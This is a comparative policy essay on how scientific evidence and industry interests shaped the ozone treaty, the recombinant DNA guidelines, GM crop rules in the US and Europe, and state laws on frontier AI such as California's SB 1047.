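In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Other researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years, and promised to stop producing CFCs if credible evidence showed a significant threat to health. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, quotes the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

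Consumers acted before the government did. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1975, the household products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The EPA banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, at little cost, because pumps and other propellants could replace them. European governments refused to do the same.

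Alarm about ozone loss then faded. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of 2 to 4 percent, down from the 10 to 15 percent scientists had previously expected. American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. Developing countries got ten more years, and members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

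In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they added more chemicals to the list.

### The scientists and their allies

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) attributes the timing and strictness of the treaty's rules largely to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. They persuaded some officials and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Haas argues that their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the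 conditions under which every other government and company had to decide.

*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list of the community's members, includes Molina and Rowland; Robert Watson of NASA; Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, whose team found the ozone hole; and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Haas interviewed more than 35 people in four countries between 1988 and 1990 and used files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme, including the report of a 1987 meeting at which scientists compared their models' forecasts under different limits on CFCs. Negotiators could then argue about which limit to choose as well as whether the theory was right.

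Some of the best evidence for Haas's argument comes from DuPont. In the early 1980s the company hired an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, who later became the only industry member of the NASA panel. When the panel reported in 1988, McFarland and a colleague told their division's director that CFC production had to stop almost entirely, and senior managers agreed within days.

But Haas counts Benedick and other officials as members of the community, which makes it less surprising that the community influenced official policy. Scientists also still disagreed in 1986 about whether chlorine or natural processes had caused the ozone hole, and the measurements that largely settled the question came just after the treaty was signed. Maxwell and Briscoe think fear of the unexplained hole moved the negotiations more than agreement among experts did.

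Britain's response is also hard to explain by ideas alone. British scientists discovered the ozone hole and published their findings openly, yet their government led the opposition to strict limits on CFCs, partly to protect ICI, a chemical company and large exporter. The European Community agreed to ban CFCs only in March 1989, after a British expert group had published two reports and DuPont had announced that it would stop making the chemicals.

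### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe offer a commercial explanation. The aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity, and by the late 1970s the two most common CFCs made little money. Their inflation-adjusted price barely moved for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. DuPont had already identified possible substitutes, but no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create the market.

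Buyers had limited reason to resist. If a $600 refrigerator holds 60 cents' worth of CFCs and the substitute costs $4, the refrigerator costs about half a percent more to make. The manufacturers mainly worried that a sudden change would make existing equipment useless.

DuPont also preferred a worldwide rule to an American one. It and other American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. The EPA wanted to end production within ten years, and DuPont wanted twenty or thirty. A treaty that bound its foreign rivals and required only a 50 percent cut was better for the company than the domestic law it expected.

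Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that environmental regulation works best when regulated firms benefit from it. They call such cases Stiglerian and contrast them with Olsonian cases, in which the benefits are spread across many people. They accept in a 1993 conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, that regulatory capture can serve the public, though at the expense of consumers and of companies shut out of the market. In Olsonian cases, governments have to buy off powerful losers. The ozone treaty largely fits the Stiglerian type, since small producers in developing countries lost the most and DuPont expected to gain.

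Some of the treaty's text supports this reading. The 1987 treaty did not limit HCFCs, less harmful chemicals related to CFCs that the industry was relying on as substitutes. In 1990, governments rejected compulsory licensing, which would have made companies share their technology with developing countries.

DuPont did not control what followed, however. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits that producers would make as CFCs became scarce, and it voted to phase out the most widely used HCFC. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. If DuPont had planned the treaty for profit, it would have wanted a different outcome.

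### Were the substitutes ready?

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough before it changed sides. Sunstein also attributes the American industry's shift in 1986 partly to progress on substitutes. If that is right, the interest-group account becomes much stronger, because DuPont's interests would have changed before its position did.

DuPont's spending on substitutes suggests the opposite. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s and revived the programme only in 1986. DuPont then spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

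Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the question with American patents. The study compares 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best substitutes with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, few patents mentioned the substitutes, and the number was not growing. It then rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and the increase became statistically significant in 1989. Another method, which builds a comparison group to match the substitutes' earlier history, gives a rise of about 135 percent.

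Companies may have kept inventions secret before the treaty, but it would have given them a strong reason to file patents at once, before a competitor did. Dugoua found that patents increased gradually instead of jumping. Chemists had known the substitute molecules for decades, but they still had to test whether the molecules were poisonous, work out how to make them cheaply and adapt equipment to them. In 1986, DuPont therefore had good reason to expect that substitutes would work, but did not yet have them ready to sell.

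### Benefits, costs and the Kyoto treaty

Sunstein attributes US support for the treaty to the national interest rather than DuPont's. In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided, with the EPA favouring strict controls and the budget office opposing them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein thinks the study helped to settle the dispute.

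To show how much the calculation mattered, Sunstein compares Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from richer countries. His estimates for Montreal come from the EPA, and those for Kyoto draw on a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Estimate for the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
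| Benefits if the treaty takes effect | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefits if the United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | None |

The United States expected about $170 in benefits for every dollar spent on the ozone treaty, and about four cents for every dollar spent on the Kyoto Protocol. Its benefits from protecting the ozone layer would have exceeded its costs even if it had acted alone, but the treaty was still worth having because other countries' emissions were growing. Forecast ozone loss by 2050 was 15.7 percent without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 percent with the treaty. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002) also concludes that the treaty cut emissions further than countries would have without cooperating.

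The Senate's votes were consistent with the figures. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that seriously harmed the economy or exempted developing countries. Sunstein points out that European governments, which had resisted the ozone treaty, supported Kyoto partly because it required less of them. Germany promised an 8 percent cut when its emissions had already fallen by 10 percent, mainly because East German industry had collapsed.

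The comparison is less clear-cut than the table makes it look. The Senate voted on climate three years before Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates, so it cannot have relied on them. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the same facts. Other estimates of Kyoto's cost varied widely. An early Clinton administration analysis put it at $70 to $110 a year for the average family, while an industry-funded study that Sunstein calls "wildly inflated" put it at $2,700 per household. Companies with a stake in the treaty were therefore helping to shape what people believed about its cost. In a response published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects that ozone depletion and climate change are too different to compare and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method.

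Sunstein's account also fits poorly with the interest-group account, although both are about interests. The treaty's benefits were mostly skin cancer deaths avoided between the 1980s and 2165. Many of the people who would gain had not been born, and none had organised. An official who acted on that calculation was relying on a forecast from the scientists' models. The benefits of Kyoto were just as diffuse, but no large industry expected to profit from it, and American companies fought it.

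### The order of events

| Date and position | Science | Threat of domestic law | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975: DuPont opposes limits; Johnson Wax drops CFCs | A new hypothesis | Bills in Congress and a dozen states | Cheap for sprays only |
| 1980: DuPont helps found a lobby against further limits | Academy forecasts 16 percent loss | EPA proposes wider controls | Candidates identified, but too toxic or costly |
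| September 1986: DuPont supports worldwide limits | Hole found, cause disputed | DuPont expects strict American rules | About five years away |
| 1987: European producers accept only limits that allow some growth | Same evidence | Weak in most of Europe | Research under way, but DuPont thought to be ahead |
| March 1988: DuPont announces its exit | Losses found in the north | Faster timetable expected | Large research programme |
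| By 1990: ICI sees a market in substitutes | CFCs' role established | European ban agreed in 1989 | Factories planned or being built |

The rows for 1980 and 1986 are the most useful comparison. In both years CFCs earned DuPont little and the company knew of possible substitutes, yet it organised against regulation in 1980 and asked for some in 1986. Low profits and knowledge of substitutes therefore cannot by themselves explain the change. The ozone hole had appeared between those years, and in June 1986 DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried.

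The interest-group account can explain why DuPont wanted a treaty. The EPA's 1980 proposal covered only the United States, so it would have shifted business to European rivals, while by 1986 a worldwide rule was possible. But the account does not explain why a treaty had become possible, which had much to do with the ozone hole. The reason for DuPont's retreat from research is less clear. Greenpeace dates the retreat to when Reagan took office in 1981, before the Academy lowered its forecasts. If so, DuPont was responding to the weaker threat of regulation, before the lower forecasts gave it a better excuse.

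DuPont's managers said that science alone led the company to decide in 1988 to stop making CFCs, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, since DuPont had committed to substitutes two years earlier. Its vice-president for external affairs also argued that if DuPont waited, other producers would leave first and take the credit. New scientific findings probably determined when DuPont left, but the decision was easier because the company already expected to make money from other products.

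Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that neither a chemical company's pursuit of profit nor consensus among experts is enough to explain the treaty. The sequence of events suggests that the two worked together, in that a scientific finding changed what the company expected governments to do, and a possible substitute changed what it would cost to comply.

Suppose a company earns $100 million from an old chemical and would lose $200 million if its own government suddenly banned it. It can fight all regulation or support a gradual worldwide phase-out. If it thinks a sudden ban has a 10 percent chance of passing despite its lobbying, it can expect to gain $70 million on average by fighting. If a frightening discovery raises that chance to 50 percent, it can expect to lose $50 million on average by fighting.

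If the company could earn $20 million from a substitute under the gradual phase-out, it would change sides once it put the chance of a sudden ban above about 27 percent. A company with no substitute, which would lose $150 million even in a gradual phase-out, would keep fighting until the chance passed 83 percent. The same discovery can therefore turn one company into a supporter while its competitor stays opposed.

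Falkner shows that the substitutes for CFCs also shaped the later rules. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, while ICI moved more decisively to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted HCFCs phased out early, while the United States was more cautious, nearly the reverse of their positions on CFCs. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* reports that, twenty years after the CFC ban, DuPont was supporting a phase-out of HFCs as well. One of its managers explained, "This is an industry where you make money at the beginning and the end."

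## Rules for genetic engineering and modified crops

In the 1970s, biologists who worked on genes halted some of their own experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, whereas in the ozone case scientists persuaded governments to restrict an industry. The biologists' rules governed American laboratories without any act of Congress, and officials loosened them year by year. When companies used the same technology to modify crops, the United States regulated the crops lightly and Europe almost shut them out. The science was the same in both places, so modified crops are a good test of how well ideas and interests each explain differences between countries.

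### The halt and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. They use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and insert a piece of DNA from another species. They then return the loop to a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece each time it divides. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), points out that a bacterium with a frog gene is not half frog, since the added DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the total.

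In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that a younger biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed that part of the experiment. By 1973 a new enzyme had made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

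In July 1974 the Academy's committee, led by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, to write guidelines.

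Material interests do not easily explain the halt. Biologists competed to publish first, and anyone who paused risked losing a discovery to someone who did not. No regulator had asked them to stop. Two of the inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent on the technique that same year, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, so they had a reason to carry on.

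Interests are easier to see at the conference that followed, at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg chose the guests, about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the profession could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the last evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that an accident might bring, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

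The next morning they approved the organisers' draft with only four or five votes against. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a halt, voted against it, as did Cohen, because he would not endorse wording he had not seen. A day later the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Containment levels

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment around the experiment, at one of four levels, with a barrier built into the organism.

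| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

The second barrier, biological containment, relied on microbes that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Level EK1 used K-12, the harmless standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that hardly exist in nature. Tests had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the foreign DNA. EK3 also required tests in animals and people to confirm this.

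The guidelines then set a minimum combination of laboratory and strain for each type of experiment and banned some experiments altogether. Scientists who wanted to copy random pieces of primate DNA, for example, could use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a less expensive P3 laboratory with a more severely weakened EK3 strain.

The advisory committee that designed this system began with 14 members, all scientists. It added two laymen in 1976, at its own suggestion.

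### The dispute in Cambridge

That year Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with the university, saw a newspaper story about the plan. Time's *Doomsday* quoted his warning: "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." The city council obtained a three-month pause in the riskier research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and later extended it into 1977.

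The scientists at Asilomar had asked how to manage risks inside laboratories. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to turn this into a question of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers. Residents of East Cambridge, his political base, lived near factories and had long complained that nobody considered their health when choosing industrial sites.

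The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council agreed in February 1977, over Vellucci's opposition, and banned P4 work in the city.

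The board's conclusion is good evidence that the scientists could persuade people with no stake in the research. But the added rules hampered the researchers. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city prohibited work he could legally do under the NIH guidelines. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until the university finished its laboratory.

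### Why Congress passed no law

The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took federal money for this research, so a drug company without that money could ignore them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills. Many researchers initially wanted a federal law. They had seen a city restrict the research, and they asked Congress for uniform national rules, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Carmakers had made the same request in the 1960s, when California began to regulate exhaust.

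Senator Edward Kennedy, who had led the attack on airline regulation, proposed much stricter rules than the researchers had in mind. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes his proposal for a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Non-biologists would hold six of its eleven seats. Kennedy also wanted cities and states to remain free to set stricter rules.

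Harvard cared most about whether federal rules would override local ones. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The House bill let federal rules override local ones. When an amendment weakened that clause, Harvard withdrew its support, and a committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Senate aides expected Kennedy's bill to fail without a similar override, which Kennedy would not accept.

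Meanwhile, the fear that had produced the bills was fading. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the K-12 strain into a dangerous germ. Many scientists testified to Congress that they had exaggerated the risk. None of the 16 bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and the guidelines never became mandatory for private companies nationwide.

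Interests and beliefs both help explain why Congress did nothing. The universities were few and well organised, unlike the residents who might have wanted inspectors. But the universities had wanted a law of their own and did not get it, so lobbying alone cannot explain the outcome. The change in expert opinion also gave Congress less reason to settle the argument over local rules.

### Evidence or autonomy

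In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones. It also added outsiders to the national committee and to universities' local committees. After that it revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them. From 1980 companies could voluntarily submit their work for NIH review, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983.

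The usual account is that responsible scientists acted before anyone had proved a danger and relaxed as the evidence came in. Talbot, an NIH official, writes that thousands of laboratories had by then made millions of recombinant molecules without demonstrating any hazard. An exchange at Asilomar also supports this account, though it is less flattering to the scientists. A British specialist in intestinal bacteria asked the panel on plasmids which of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had little such experience. The experts on genes who wrote the first rules relaxed after hearing from experts on infection.

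The historian Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, rejects this story and argues that governments, corporations, scientists and other interested groups used their influence to settle the matter without resolving the technical questions. On this account, Asilomar's main effect was to define the issue as a technical one that biologists should handle. The growing biotechnology industry then pressed for looser rules, and researchers wanted to keep control of their own work.

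The order of events partly supports Wright. The NIH published its first plan for risk experiments in April 1979, four months after the first major loosening of its guidelines. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, had already complained that "there's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down". Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, suspected the NIH of weakening the guidelines before Congress could write them into law. Talbot denied this and said the revisions had begun before the latest bill.

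Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) compares the United States with Britain, where the official advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers. British and American policy differed from 1976 to 1978, although scientists in both countries had the same evidence. After that, worries about international competition outweighed the unions' reservations, and the two policies converged again. The earlier difference is the best evidence for Wright's argument, because it suggests that who sat on the advisory group affected how it interpreted the same evidence.

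Still, the scientists' reassessment has held up. Fifteen years after Asilomar, Fredrickson reported that none of the imagined hazards had appeared. Interests better explain why nobody extended the rules to companies. If the experts were right, most commercial work would have needed only light containment, so a binding rule would have cost the companies little.

### Beyond the reach of the guidelines

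Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. The model let scientists put interim rules in force within a day, revise them quickly as they learned more, and help shape practice abroad. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped develop guidelines in both Europe and North America.

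The NIH guidelines worked because most biologists depended on government grants, which the agency could withhold. Companies did not need the grants. AI companies' safety frameworks, a form of self-regulation, have the same weakness, since no public funder can withdraw money from a developer that ignores its promises.

Local governments partly filled the gap in biotechnology with their own rules, which some companies came to welcome. When Biogen looked for a laboratory in 1980, one of its investors warned against the strict rules in Cambridge. But Biogen's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive noted that the fight in Cambridge was already over. Biogen then negotiated with the city to update its ordinance for industrial production. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused to apply for a new permit every year, because the city could then have shut down a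 plant that had cost millions of dollars.

The experience of another company, the Genetics Institute, shows why Biogen valued settled rules. It first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules, but faced 200 suspicious residents and the threat of a complete ban. It moved to Cambridge in 1982. Mayor Vellucci, who now wanted the jobs and tax revenue, privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted him there. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules on recombinant DNA.

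Californian companies instead chose towns with few or no rules. Companies with similar products therefore took different positions, depending on how much they needed a particular location and how frightened its residents were.

### Light rules for American crops

Monsanto, an American chemical company that became the leading seller of modified seeds, wanted the federal government to provide similar reassurance. *Biotechnology Food*, a 2001 New York Times investigation by Kurt Eichenwald, Gina Kolata and Melody Petersen, reports that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation. The company had no modified food to sell yet, but it expected customers to trust products that the government had checked.

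The White House had published its general policy that June, in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It held that existing laws were enough and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics, regardless of how it was made. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a crop could become a plant pest, the EPA would cover pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would cover food. Some products fit the existing laws awkwardly. For example, the EPA extended a law on toxic chemicals to certain engineered microbes by classifying them as "new chemical substances".

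The Times investigation found that Monsanto later grew impatient with the cautious approach and that the government again followed its lead. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most modified foods like any others and let companies decide whether to consult it. This fits Stigler's theory well, since the company got rules when it wanted them and looser ones when it changed its mind. But most scientific bodies agreed that the method of breeding did not by itself make food dangerous, so officials could have reached the same policy without pressure.

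American farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2014 these made up more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soya and cotton.

### Europe's halt on approvals

By contrast, a 1990 European directive required special authorisation for releasing any genetically modified organism, however harmless the product seemed, and gave every member government a say.

The first shipments of modified American soya reached Europe in autumn 1996. That March, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a modified maize against the wishes of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it anyway. Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and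 Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's halt on approving modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether Europe could require approval for it. By then the EU had adopted its labelling rules and resumed approvals, so the ruling changed little for European farmers. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so. Europeans grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

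### Seed companies, supermarkets and trust

In *The Political Economy of Agricultural Biotechnology Policies* (2009), the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman explain the difference between American and European rules mainly by who stood to gain. American companies led in modified seeds, which reduce the need for some pesticides, while European companies were strong in pesticides. Many European farmers had less to gain from the seeds than large American maize and soya farms did, and could benefit from limits on competing imports. Campaign groups had interests too, because a popular cause attracts members and donations.

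This account fits poorly with the European companies that developed modified crops themselves. The maize that the Commission approved in 1997 came from a Swiss company, and the European industry lobbied publicly for approvals. The account also fits poorly with the timing, since European policy changed a great deal between 1996 and 1999 while the stakes of farmers and chemical companies changed little.

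Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins, in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003), look at how united each side was. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers acted together. In Europe, campaigners turned food retailers and manufacturers against the seed companies. European institutions also helped the critics, because a minority of governments could block an approval and a single government could impose its own ban.

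A simple calculation shows how campaigners could split the industry. Suppose a supermarket chain sells £10 billion of food a year at a 25 percent margin, and modified ingredients would save it £2 million. If 1 percent of its customers went elsewhere because of the ingredients, it would lose £100 million in sales and £25 million in margin. The chain would be better off dropping them if even one customer in a thousand would otherwise leave. The shoppers do not face Olson's problem of organising a large group, because each can use a different shop without coordinating with the others.

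From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a cheap, clearly labelled paste made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. They withdrew it in 1999 after a wave of hostile press coverage, although the British government still supported the technology.

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel puts more weight on trust. He argues that American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, when the positions reversed. Food scandals had convinced Europeans that their regulators were too lax, while American politicians became more divided over regulation. Vogel finds the same reversal for risks unrelated to modified seeds, such as toxic chemicals. This makes it harder to attribute Europe's policy on crops to the seed and pesticide trade alone.

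Each account explains some of the variation better than the other.

| Difference to explain | Farm, chemical and seed interests | Trust, campaigns and retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Europe turned against modified crops in the late 1990s | Weak: the industry's stakes had barely changed | Strong: the beef scandal and the campaigns came first |
| Spain plants modified maize and Austria bans it | Strong: Spain has a serious insect pest and imports much of its animal feed | Partial: opposition was much stronger in Austria |
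| Europe imports modified soya for animals but sells little modified food | Strong: livestock farmers need cheap feed | Strong: meat from these animals needs no label, so shoppers do not notice |
| The United States kept light rules after a food scare of its own | Strong: farmers and companies stayed united | Mixed: Americans still trusted their regulators, but most wanted labels |

The American scare came in 2000, when campaigners found that taco shells contained maize the government had approved only for animals. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but federal rules stayed much the same. When Vermont required labels on modified food in July 2016, Congress overrode it within weeks. The national standard that replaced Vermont's law let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers had to scan.

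Beliefs therefore best explain when Europe changed course, and organised interests best explain the exceptions it allowed. Interests explain more of the American result, because the industry managed to avoid plain labels even though polls consistently showed that large majorities wanted labelling.

### Gene editing in 2026

Europe has begun to loosen its rules. Newer techniques can change a plant's genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants still fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms, and farm and seed groups campaigned to change the law. The European Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in December 2025, and Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced its formal adoption on June 17.

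The law creates two categories, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Plants with a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Plants with more extensive changes must still go through the old risk assessment and authorisation. For the first category, Europe has in effect adopted the American principle of 1986, which is to judge the plant rather than the method used to create it.

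A coalition of 30 farm and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). This fits the interest-group account, since farmers and food companies that had been divided over the older crops now largely agreed. According to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

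The older arguments still influenced the text. At Parliament's request, the lighter category excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits that made Monsanto's seeds profitable and that European campaigners attacked most. Breeders may patent edited plants, with safeguards meant to keep them affordable for farmers. The rules apply two years after the law enters into force, so no plants in the lighter category can be grown in Europe under them before mid-2028.

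## State laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

Congress never made the 1970s guidelines on genetic engineering binding on companies, and it has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI either, so the states have gone first. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed the most ambitious attempt, a bill called SB 1047. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws based on one of its ideas, that developers of the most powerful models should publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe and follow it. These laws left out most of what the industry had disliked in SB 1047. The same legislator wrote SB 1047 and the law California enacted, and largely the same companies lobbied on both, so it is fairly easy to see which provisions had to be dropped for a bill to pass.

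### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had been going to evening discussions in the city where researchers and entrepreneurs argued about the future of AI. The bill had three sponsors, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published the advocates' side of the story from anonymous sources. The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, supplied technical expertise. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for academics.

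The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The number of operations roughly indicates how capable a model is. Before training such a model, developers had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. They had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

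The penalties grew with the cost of a model's computing power. If that cost was $500 million, the state attorney general could seek up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger, and up to $150 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

Wiener had already weakened the bill somewhat by then. According to *California Blinks*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, he gave up a clause that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. He also dropped a planned oversight division in the state's technology department, although the final text created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models elsewhere in the government.

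### The vote and the veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's company xAI supported it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did not support an earlier version but came to favour the bill after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because precise tests written into law would soon be out of date.

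The bill had support outside the industry too. Opponents published a poll with loaded wording, so supporters commissioned another with questions both sides had agreed on. In that poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, partly because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly had passed the bill with six votes fewer than that. Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

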